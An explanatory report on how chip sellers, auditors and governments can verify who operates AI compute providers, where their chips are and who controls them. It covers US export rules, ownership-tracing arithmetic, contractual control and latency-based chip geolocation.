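# Verifying who runs AI compute, where it is and who controls it

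## What is verified about a compute provider, and why

A compute provider is a company that operates AI chips in data centres and either uses them for others or rents them out. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are among the best known. Most developers of large AI models depend on such companies because they cannot afford the chips, buildings and electricity up front. Governments have begun to regulate AI through these companies. The United States restricts who may receive the most capable chips and, since 19 November 2026, who may rent time on them remotely. Such rules work only if someone can verify who the provider is, where its chips are and who controls it. This verifier may be a chip seller, an auditor, a landlord, a lender or a government.

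### The chain from designer to user

Several companies handle the hardware before it reaches a provider. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, a foundry manufactures it, and a packaging company joins the finished silicon to its memory and tests it. Even at this stage, one company may not know what the next is doing. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, describes foundries that cannot tell how powerful a chip will be once another firm has packaged it, and whose contracts may forbid them to study the customer's design file.

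A server maker then mounts the chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and sells the machines directly or through distributors. A landlord supplies a building with power and cooling. An operator runs the machines as a cloud service, on hardware that it owns or leases. The operator's customer rents capacity and can use it or sublet it. The final user is whoever trains or runs a model on the chips.

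One company can fill several of these roles, but a site can also have a different company in each, so there can be several correct answers to whose data centre it is. In an invented example, a hall in Johor, Malaysia, holds 356 chips. A property fund owns the building. A leasing company owns the servers, which a Taiwanese firm assembled, and a bank holds them as security for a loan. Tanjung Compute, a Singapore company, operates them. A reseller in Dubai rents the whole hall from Tanjung, and the reseller's only customer is a model developer whose parent company is based in Shanghai.

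Each company in such a chain has good evidence about those it deals with directly and little about anyone else. The server maker knows who paid, the landlord knows who signed the lease and how much power the hall draws, and the operator knows which accounts log in. This is why the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) addresses its advice on the November rule to everyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies hardware to a data centre outside the United States, not only to cloud companies.

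### Identity, location and control

A provider makes separate claims about its identity, location and control. The identity claim is that it is a particular legal entity, with a given name, registration number and directors. The location claim is that particular chips are at a given address. The control claim is about who can direct what the provider does, whether through shares, contracts, finance, management or technical access to the machines.

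Suppose Tanjung Compute tells its chip supplier that it is the Singapore company of that name, that its 356 chips are in the Johor hall, and that its two founders run it. Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. The register entry may be correct and the directors real people, but the chips left Johor a month after delivery and a foreign lender chooses the customers. Or all 356 chips may be in the hall, but the firm running them uses the name of a Tanjung Compute that stopped trading last year, and people the founders don't know direct it. Or the founders may direct everything, but they bought the chips through another firm using Tanjung's name and keep them in a different country.

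Each claim about a compute provider needs its own evidence. A verifier could know exactly where a chip is without knowing who rents it, or know who owns the provider without knowing whether its chips ever arrived.

Legal tests often use something narrower than control. US chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, have their headquarters. In the first version of the Tanjung story, the lender directs the business through a loan agreement and may own no shares. In the second, outsiders can be in charge without there being a parent company.

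### Which policies depend on these facts

Export controls depend most directly on who runs compute, where it is and who controls it. From October 2023, the United States required a licence to export advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips would be installed in a third country. The rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of importers. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier official advice that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

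While that reading held, a seller could concentrate on the buyer and the destination. The November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by persons in China and other listed countries. For the Johor hall, the decisive company is now the developer at the end of the chain, which has no contract with the chip seller.

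Reporting rules need the same facts for a different purpose, counting chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A national total based on such disclosures will be too high if the operator and the leasing company both report the same servers, and too low if each assumes the other has reported them. Any international AI agreement that relied on declared chips would have the same problem and would also create a motive to hide some chips.

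### Measuring the size of a cluster

Rules that apply only to large amounts of computing need a unit. The US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP, which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines for a single chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the largest number that goes into the multiplication. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on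 8-bit numbers. Where a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Higher speeds that a manufacturer quotes for data full of zeros, which the chip can skip, do not.

Licence applicants calculate the TPP of a group of chips by adding up the TPP of each one, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the export rules, checked in August 2026. Suppose the Johor hall holds 32 servers with eight modern chips each, and each chip performs 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Each chip then has 16,000 TPP, and the group has 256 × 16,000 = 4,096,000. Another 100 older chips at 4,800 TPP each add 480,000, for a total of 4,576,000.

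The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The Johor hall is well below the threshold, but three such halls, networked to work as one and all rented by the same Chinese company, would total 13,728,000 TPP and exceed it. The hard part is finding out that three tenants with different names are one customer. TPP also measures capacity rather than work done, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

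### The provider as checker

Besides being checked themselves, compute providers are well placed to check others. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the fullest early proposal for using them this way. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a seller investigates who its customer is, who owns the customer and what the customer will do with the product. Banks have had to make such checks for decades. Egan and Heim credit Microsoft with having already suggested KYC for AI, and they worked out how a scheme might run.

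The proposed threshold was the total number of operations a customer's project would use. Clouds bill by the chip-hour, so a provider can work out that total from its invoices without looking at the customer's data. Before a customer reached the threshold, the provider would collect its proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and check them against government registers. It would also ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would then watch for changes in use, keep records and report customers that fitted a high-risk profile set by the government.

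The case for working through providers is that renting out a chip leaves more control over its use than selling it. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, pointed out that a seller cannot stop or change how a chip is used once it has gone abroad. A cloud operator can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, later widened the argument and gave providers four functions: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them. They also argued that billing data and similar information can indicate whether a customer is training a model or only running one.

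Egan and Heim acknowledged that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and that some cloud providers sell services designed to keep the provider from seeing the customer's data. They also acknowledged that customers might split a large project into pieces below the threshold. Bank customers did this when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime. The banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

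The scheme also needs an honest provider. Egan and Heim had in mind a few large American companies with compliance departments and reputations to protect. A small operator that depends on one concealed customer for its income has a strong incentive to run its KYC check badly. Providers therefore need to be checked too, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore provider, is an attempt to do that after the chips were sold.

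The US government acted on part of the proposal almost at once. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers who trained models with possible uses in cyberattacks, at first those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export licences have since brought back the provider's second role. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for an application to sell H200-class chips to China to be considered on its merits, the exporter must certify that the recipient will run "rigorous" KYC procedures on remote users, and must list remote users from certain countries. Under the November rule, suppliers should also hold records of a data centre's checks on its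 own customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The version that has returned, the November rule, is much stricter than what Egan and Heim proposed. They wanted to bar only companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties under special export restrictions, and advised against excluding whole countries. The November rule requires a licence depending on where the customer is headquartered. Its threshold is also much lower. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and a customer with that capacity, running nonstop at its theoretical peak, would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

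### Kinds of rule and kinds of error

Rules differ in how tightly they specify the method of checking. A closed list allows only the methods it names. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule, for example, a foundry can overcome the licence requirement for certain advanced chips only in three listed ways. An open-ended clause states the assurance required and leaves the method to the verifier or the provider, as when the bureau undertakes to confirm exporters' certificates "using any methods it deems appropriate". A mixed rule is a list that can grow under stated conditions. A hypothetical rule of this kind might allow register extracts and site visits, plus any other method that a government laboratory has tested and approved.

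Gaming a check means satisfying its wording while defeating its purpose. A chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory raises a red flag that the foundry must resolve before it proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security described how a customer could game this check by ordering a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and having another company package it into a product above the performance limit.

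Any check can pass a false claim, which is a false acceptance, or fail a true one, which is a false rejection. Suppose 1,000 providers apply and 20 of them are lying. A check that passes one false claim in ten and fails one true claim in twenty will let 2 liars through and turn away 49 honest companies. Nearly three quarters of the 67 providers it fails are therefore honest. Adding checks makes false rejection more likely. An honest provider that faces three independent checks with these error rates, for identity, location and control, will fail at least one of them about 14 per cent of the time.

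Simple arithmetic may not predict how often a check accepts false claims. A provider that intends to deceive will study the check and look for the false claim most likely to pass, so an error rate measured on careless applicants will underestimate how often determined ones succeed.

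## Tracing who owns and controls a provider

To find out who directs a compute provider, a verifier starts with the company's entry in an official register and traces its shareholders and their owners until it reaches individuals. It then looks for anyone who can direct the provider without owning any of it. The evidence usually gets weaker along the way. A government office keeps the company's entry, but the names of the owners at the top often come from a form that the company filled in.

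### From the register to the owners

Tanjung Compute is the invented Singapore company that runs the hall in Johor. Singapore's company registry sells an extract with Tanjung's registration number, status, registered address, officers and shareholders. The registry confirms that a company with that number exists and that someone filed these details. The number matters more than the name because another company can trade under a similar name. If Tanjung Compute were defunct, an impostor using its name would fail this check, provided the verifier bought the extract from the registry instead of accepting a copy from the provider.

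Many companies also have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code used internationally. The organisations that issue these codes compare each company's details with its local register. The record may also name the parent that includes the company in its accounts.

A genuine company extract does not show that the person placing the order represents the company, because anyone can buy one. The verifier therefore calls the company on a number it found independently, asks for the board resolution that authorises the signatory, and checks that payment comes from an account in the company's name.

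The company register and a passport copy show that a named person is a director, but not that this person makes the decisions. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there. Service firms supply such directors to foreign owners for a fee, and a person who sits on 150 boards is not running all of those companies.

The quality of evidence about shareholders depends on where the company is registered. Singapore's registry keeps the official list of shareholders for private companies. Delaware doesn't collect shareholders' names, so a seller has to ask a Delaware company for its share ledger, and only the company vouches for it. In the British Virgin Islands, the usual document is a certificate of incumbency, in which the company's registered agent, who is paid by the company, lists its directors and shareholders. All these records name the legal holder of the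 shares, who may be holding them for someone else.

If a shareholder is a company, the verifier repeats the same checks on that company and on each company above it, up to the ultimate parent and then its beneficial owners. Audited group accounts help because accounting standards generally require a parent to include the companies it controls, and an outside auditor signs the result. If a Shenzhen group's accounts list Tanjung as a subsidiary, Tanjung has a parent, even if its own share register doesn't show one.

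Most laws set the threshold for beneficial ownership at about 25 per cent. The United Kingdom and Singapore count anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove most of the board, and anyone with significant influence by other means. The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, changes "more than 25 per cent" to "25 per cent or more". If four partners own a company equally, all of them are beneficial owners under the new wording, but possibly none of them meets the ownership test under the old one. When nobody qualifies, anti-money-laundering rules commonly require the company to name its senior managers instead, so the person listed as the beneficial owner may be an employee.

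A chip seller can rarely look up a provider's beneficial owners. Singapore does not open its register of beneficial owners to the public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to the European registers in November 2022, and the United States has exempted its domestic companies from reporting beneficial owners since March 2025. The seller usually has to rely on a declaration signed by the provider, supported by whatever it can confirm from registers and accounts further down the ownership chain.

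### Ownership arithmetic

Even with complete records, the verifier has to decide how to count. Suppose a restricted company, R, holds 60 per cent of a holding company, H, and H holds 60 per cent of a provider, P. Multiplying the stakes gives R

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36,

or 36 per cent of P. A test that multiplies stakes and draws the line at 50 per cent would clear P. But R can outvote everyone else at H and so decide how H votes, and H can outvote everyone else at P. R therefore controls P. In a longer chain the gap is wider. With four links of 51 per cent each, R's multiplied share is only 6.8 per cent, yet it has a majority at every step.

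The alternative method treats everything H owns as R's if R holds at least half of H. That makes R's stake in P 60 per cent. The US Treasury uses this method in its 50 Percent Rule for financial sanctions. The choice of method also matters when R owns part of P both directly and through H. Suppose R holds 60 per cent of H, H holds 40 per cent of P, and R holds another 15 per cent of P directly. Multiplying the stakes gives R 24 + 15 = 39 per cent of P, while the alternative method gives 40 + 15 = 55 per cent.

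Following majorities can also miss an owner who has control. If R holds 49 per cent of H and H holds all of P, this method attributes none of P to R, while multiplying the stakes gives 49 per cent. R may well control H if thousands of small shareholders hold the other 51 per cent and few of them vote. It makes sense to calculate both figures and investigate when they differ widely.

Testing each holder separately leaves another gap. If two restricted companies each own 30 per cent of P, P passes a 50 per cent test applied to one holder at a time, but fails if the verifier adds their stakes, which total 60 per cent. Adding stakes catches holders who cooperate secretly, but it can also reject a provider whose holders are rivals and have never agreed on anything. The verifier accepts these false rejections to avoid having to prove a secret agreement.

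Adding stakes together only works if the verifier knows who holds them. Suppose four restricted companies hold 24 per cent of P each and a manager holds the remaining 4 per cent. The four together hold 96 per cent, well over a 50 per cent threshold, but a register that records only people above 25 per cent may show nobody except the manager. British law deals with part of this problem by treating each party to a joint arrangement as holding all the shares the arrangement covers. Each of the four would then count as a 96 per cent holder, but this depends on their admitting that the arrangement exists. A 50 per cent test that adds stakes together therefore needs information about holdings well below the usual reporting threshold.

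An owner's percentage of the votes can also differ from its percentage of the shares. If R owns 20 per cent of the shares, but each of its shares has ten votes and everyone else's has one, R has 200 of every 280 votes, or 71 per cent.

### The suspended 50 per cent rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own 50 per cent test for export controls, known as the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025. BIS lists foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. These restrictions had historically not applied to the companies that a listed company owned, as the law firm Fenwick notes, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary set up under another name. The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule counts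 both direct and indirect stakes and adds together those of different listed holders, so two with 30 per cent each would be enough.

According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), a provider whose listed owners face different restrictions is subject to the strictest ones, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. A provider owned 45 per cent by one listed company and 5 per cent by another could therefore face the second company's restrictions.

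The rule also covers incomplete ownership information. Under a new warning sign, Red Flag 29, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds that an exporter who cannot determine the percentage may need a licence before proceeding. Hiding a stake therefore makes the customer's purchase harder, at least once the exporter has found some trace of it.

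The rule applied for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension covers listed parties from every country, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it until 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. During the suspension, BIS's list-based restrictions apply only to the companies and addresses listed.

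Sellers cannot ignore ownership in the meantime. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites BIS's warning about agents, fronts and shell companies. A seller with reason to know that a customer is acting for a listed party to get round the controls may not go ahead, whatever percentage the listed party owns. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 also continues. This seems to conflict with BIS's notice, which suspends the rule's changes to the part of the regulations that contains the red flags. A cautious seller will probably follow the advice anyway, because a partly hidden stake held by a listed company is a warning sign however the notice is read.

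The Affiliates Rule concerns only listed parties, so it would not cover a provider wholly owned by an unlisted company in Shanghai, even if the rule came back into force. A different test, which is in force now, covers that provider for advanced chips.

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that the licence requirement for buyers headquartered in China still applies. The requirement also covers buyers headquartered in Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, and any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company, just as it does to supply the parent.

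BIS moved part of the requirement into the broader AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and BIS stated in its guidance that it had not. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported criticism from Beijing but also lawyers' view that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that servers and other products containing the chips are also covered. Operators acting in good faith could keep using the hardware they already had "until further notice".

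The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could enforce the requirement on a strict liability basis, so a seller could be liable even for an honest mistake about where a parent company has its headquarters.

Yet the guidance defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) had already used both terms without explaining them. In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, asked BIS to choose between a simple test, such as the place of incorporation, and a test that weighs several connections to a country. It also asked whether a seller could rely on the customer's website, whether every customer had to sign a certificate, and how often a seller had to check again, since a headquarters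 can move without notice. The association requested specific criteria if BIS meant to identify the parent by control.

Place of incorporation is easy to check but a poor guide to who is in charge. Alibaba's listed parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Hangzhou, so a test based on incorporation alone would not treat it as Chinese. American courts use a better test to decide which state a company belongs to for lawsuits. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities, and that a mail drop or a bare office with a computer does not qualify. BIS has not said that it applies this test, but the obvious evidence to collect is the same: where the chief executive and finance director work, where the board meets, where the company pays tax as a resident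 and who can authorise large payments.

Different definitions of headquarters can give opposite answers when a group relocates. If a Shanghai group registers a new holding company in Singapore, and its shareholders exchange their shares in the Shanghai company for shares in the new one, the Singapore company becomes the ultimate parent. The whole group then stops being Chinese for this purpose on the day of the exchange if headquarters means the registered office, but remains Chinese if it means the place where the leaders work, because the same people still run the group from Shanghai. A genuine but partial move is harder to classify. If the chief executive and the finance team are in Singapore but the founder and most of the engineers are still in Shanghai, a seller could make a reasonable case for either answer.

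The wording is also awkward when a person, not a company, is at the top of the ownership chain. If someone living in Shenzhen owns a Singapore holding company that owns a provider, the highest company in the chain is the Singapore one. The test covers a company's headquarters but not an owner's nationality or home. The provider could pass unless the owner runs the holding company from Shenzhen, and the share register won't show where it is run from.

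The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the same test. It introduces a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exemption depends on monthly reports that name each party's ultimate parent (National Law Review, 2026). A provider in Johor could therefore gain from placing itself under an American holding company, so a verifier should examine a parent that makes a sale easier as closely as one that would block it.

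A provider's owner or headquarters can change after a check, so a sensible sales contract requires the buyer to report any such change, and the seller can check again before each shipment. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) treats careful inquiry into ownership and control as essential.

### Control without shares

In one version of the Tanjung story, a foreign lender chose the provider's customers without owning a share in it. Suppose a data hall cost $100 million, with $10 million from the founders and $90 million from the lender. The founders own all the shares, so the share register does not list the lender. Yet the lender may be able to take over the business if the company breaks the terms of the loan.

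Contracts can give an outsider nearly all the powers of an owner. Many Chinese internet companies have long used them this way because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership in their industries. An offshore company with foreign investors controls the Chinese business through loans to its nominal shareholders, pledges over their shares, powers of attorney and exclusive service agreements. A Chinese company could use the same kinds of contracts to control a foreign compute provider without appearing among its shareholders.

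The clues are in contracts and system records, and nearly every one of them has an ordinary explanation:

| Sign | Where to look | Ordinary explanation | What points to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Loan agreement, register of charges | Lenders usually take security and restrict asset sales | The lender approves customers and budgets, or can convert the debt into most of the shares |
| Exclusive tenancy | Customer contracts, sales by customer | New providers often build for one large customer | The customer chose the chips, guarantees the debt and can take over the machines |
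| Management contract | Service agreement, payroll | Owners without technical skills hire specialists | The manager sets prices and accepts customers, and the owner cannot dismiss it |
| Administrator access | List of privileged accounts, login records | Suppliers need access for repairs | An outsider can reassign chips or lock out the provider's own staff |
| Power over appointments | Articles of association, shareholders' agreement | Investors often get one board seat | One party can appoint most of the board or remove the chief executive |

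One of these signs alone rarely proves much. But if the same company lends the money, rents all the capacity and holds the administrator accounts, it can probably direct the provider no matter who owns the shares. Listing the person or company that holds each power shows whether one name recurs. Different names need checking too, since a lender and a tenant can belong to the same corporate group.

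Chip sellers could use a test from accounting to identify who controls a compute provider. Under American accounting rules, a company that has the power to direct the activities that most affect a business's results, and stands to make or lose a significant amount from them, must include that business in its own accounts even if it owns no shares in it. For a compute provider, those activities would be choosing customers, setting prices, buying chips and deciding who may use them.

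Landlords can see things that a seller cannot, such as whose engineers visit the building and who pays when the tenant is late. Mondaq (2026) advises data centre operators that host other companies' servers to know which chips are in the building, who owns them, and who accesses them and for what purpose. US export controls apply to goods wherever they are, so an operator outside the United States may be liable for restricted chips or users in its building even if it only rents out the space.

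### A number or a judgement

France and the European Commission have both had to decide when a cloud company is European enough to trust with sensitive data. Unlike Washington, they mainly want to keep the data beyond the reach of foreign governments, but they faced the same choice between counting shares and judging who controls the company.

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Its 2022 version requires the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU. Companies based outside the EU may not hold more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or votes individually, or more than 39 per cent collectively. Two American companies with 20 per cent each would meet the individual limit but exceed the collective one. Companies based outside the EU also may not hold a veto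 or appoint most of the board, whether by contract or under the provider's articles. These are two of the powers in the table, and ANSSI presumably banned them because share limits alone would be too easy to get round.

The Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases. Assessors score a service against eight objectives. Ownership and corporate control fall mainly under strategic sovereignty, which counts for 15 per cent of the total score. The supply chain has the largest weight, at 20 per cent, and the other six objectives cover law, data and AI, operations, technology, security and the environment. Assessors also give the service a level from 0 to 4 on each objective.

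Weighted scores let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In an invented example where strategic sovereignty is worth 15 points out of 100, a bidder that gets nothing for it and full marks for everything else scores 85. A rival with full marks for strategic sovereignty and 80 per cent for everything else scores 15 + 0.80 × 85 = 83, so it loses to the bidder that failed on ownership. To prevent this, the Commission lets buyers set a minimum level for each objective and reject bidders that fall below it, whatever their total.

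A seller, a buyer and a court can all calculate whether a stake meets a numerical ownership threshold before a deal and get the same answer. But an evader can also plan around the threshold, for example by combining a 24 per cent stake with a large loan when the threshold is 25 per cent. That arrangement is more likely to fail under a test of several factors, but two honest assessors may disagree about the same company, and a provider may not know how it will be classified until someone decides.

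For chip sales, it seems best to combine a low numerical threshold, which would settle the easy cases, with a short list of powers, any one of which would prompt a closer look in the remaining cases. SecNumCloud comes close to this, although it treats a veto as disqualifying rather than as a reason to investigate. The outcome also depends heavily on which powers are listed. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, obtained the SecNumCloud qualification in December 2025 even though its service depends on Google's cloud software.

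### How often the operator is foreign

Data centres are often operated by companies from another country. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, and searched by hand when it gave no clear answer. They found projects in 123 countries. For each project, they recorded 26 facts, including the operator, its nationality and the money invested, and they reviewed every entry manually. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

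Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Existing and planned investment in the projects totalled $360 billion. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects described as having AI applications, the American-operated share of investment was 56 per cent.

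Richardson and colleagues also report that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the total investment. That figure wrongly counts Chinese companies operating inside China as foreign. Chinese companies had 5 per cent of the investment altogether but only 1 per cent outside China. Counting their investment inside China as domestic makes the foreign share about 49 per cent and the domestic share about 15 per cent.

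The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36 per cent of the investment, or for 53 per cent of the projects. The foreign share would stay at 49 per cent if all the unidentified operators were domestic, and rise to 85 per cent if all were foreign. Some of these projects were still being planned and may not have had an operator yet. About three quarters of the investment with a known operator was foreign-run, nearly all of it by American companies.

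The choice of projects may have pushed the foreign share up. The researchers asked about "sovereign compute projects" and mentioned partnerships with large companies, which favours well-publicised deals with Microsoft, Google or Amazon over small local data halls that got no coverage. Public information on China is also thin. Richardson and colleagues call the data a sample and their results rough approximations.

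They then estimated how much of the world's computing the US government could claim authority over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it. They took another firm's estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76.

The 76 per cent figure combines a measure of capacity with a measure of money, some of which has not yet been spent. It also describes legal claims rather than control. The researchers accept that a claim gives the government control only if it can enforce the claim, the company cooperates and other countries' agreements allow it.

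The study is better evidence about well-known companies than about hidden owners. The researchers started with a list of familiar companies and their nationalities, and checked that each was really acting as the operator. They did not trace the beneficial owners of the other companies. A provider like Tanjung, with a new name and no press coverage, would probably have been left unidentified.

### Where tracing fails

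Nominees are the most common obstacle. A nominee is a person or company that holds shares or a directorship for someone else, often legally. The register shows the nominee, and the nominee's passport is genuine, so every identity check succeeds without revealing who gives the instructions, unless the nominee discloses it. Singapore has required companies to report their nominee directors and shareholders to the registry since June 2025. The public can see that a person is a nominee, but not for whom. A chip seller who finds a nominee can ask for the nominee agreement and refuse to sell without it.

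Regulators can also put pressure on the firms that supply nominees and office addresses, since a single firm may serve hundreds of companies. BIS has told these firms to work with their customers to make sure nobody uses their addresses or services to evade export controls. It may act against them even when they are not a principal party to the export. This gives them a reason to find out who their customers are, although firms in countries that don't cooperate with the United States have less to fear.

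Secret agreements are harder to find. Four shareholders with 24 per cent each may have promised in a private letter to vote together, or a founder may have agreed to hand over the shares for a dollar when asked. No registry will have the document. The verifier can require all the owners to sign a statement that no such agreement exists, and reserve the right to cancel the contract and recover the chips if the statement proves false. British law lets a company freeze the votes, dividends and sale of shares whose holder won't answer questions about who really owns or controls them. These measures deter cautious people more than determined ones, who will sign a false statement anyway.

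The effects of a secret agreement are hard to hide. If an outsider directs the provider, money or instructions have to pass between them. Dividends that leave the founder's account within days, loans that nobody repays and customers that the sales staff never met all suggest that someone else is in charge. A government with access to bank records can follow these payments. A chip seller usually can't, but it can ask for audited accounts and notice who joins the provider's negotiating calls.

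Many registries have published whatever companies filed without checking it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 beneficial owners listed in the British register as under two years old. Since November 2025 the United Kingdom has been phasing in a requirement for directors and beneficial owners to prove their identity. This prevents companies from listing infants or invented people, but a real person who lends their name to someone else will still pass. An evader can also register a holding company somewhere with no such check. If the ownership chain runs through such a place, the verifier can ask for evidence from someone with more to lose, such as the auditor of the group accounts or the bank that lent against the chips.

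## Measuring where chips are

An online chip can help to prove its location because signals can't travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, times the reply and calculates the farthest away the chip could be. This works without relying on the provider's word, as long as the reply is known to come from that chip.

### From delay to distance

Modern AI chips can identify themselves by attestation. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

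*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a verifier can combine attestation with timing. The verifier runs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known address. The server picks a random number it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. If the server reused numbers, a provider could record one reply, leave a cheap computer in Johor to repeat it, and ship the chip to China.

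The time sets a maximum distance:

d ≤ v × (t − s) / 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the server, v is the signal's speed, t is the measured time and s is the time the chip needs to sign. We divide by two because the signal travels both ways. A verifier that doesn't know the signing time can set s to zero, which makes the limit looser but still safe.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If s is zero, a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most 100t km away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 5 ms is thus within 500 km of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 ms to reply over fibre.

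A more cautious verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio and laser links through air come close to it. A chip that replies in t ms is then at most 150t km away, so the 5 ms reply puts it within 750 km. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17.3 ms. Both the fibre and vacuum limits therefore rule out Shenzhen for a 5 ms reply. For a 20 ms reply, the fibre limit of 2,000 km rules out Shenzhen, but the vacuum limit of 3,000 km does not.

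Signing time can matter more than the signal speed the verifier assumes. Suppose the Johor hall is 30 km from the server and its chips take 10 ms to sign. An honest chip replies after about 10.3 ms. At fibre speed, that puts it within 1,030 km of the server, which still excludes China. If signing took 100 ms, the limit would exceed 10,000 km and exclude very little. The verifier could safely subtract the signing time only if it were sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

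### What a slow reply means

A provider can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves almost nothing about location, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the provider may have held the reply back. A chip next to a server in Beijing could wait 50 ms before answering and appear to be up to 5,000 km away. Servers in China therefore cannot show that a chip is outside China, however they are arranged, so a sensible check requires the provider to show that its chips are close to an approved place.

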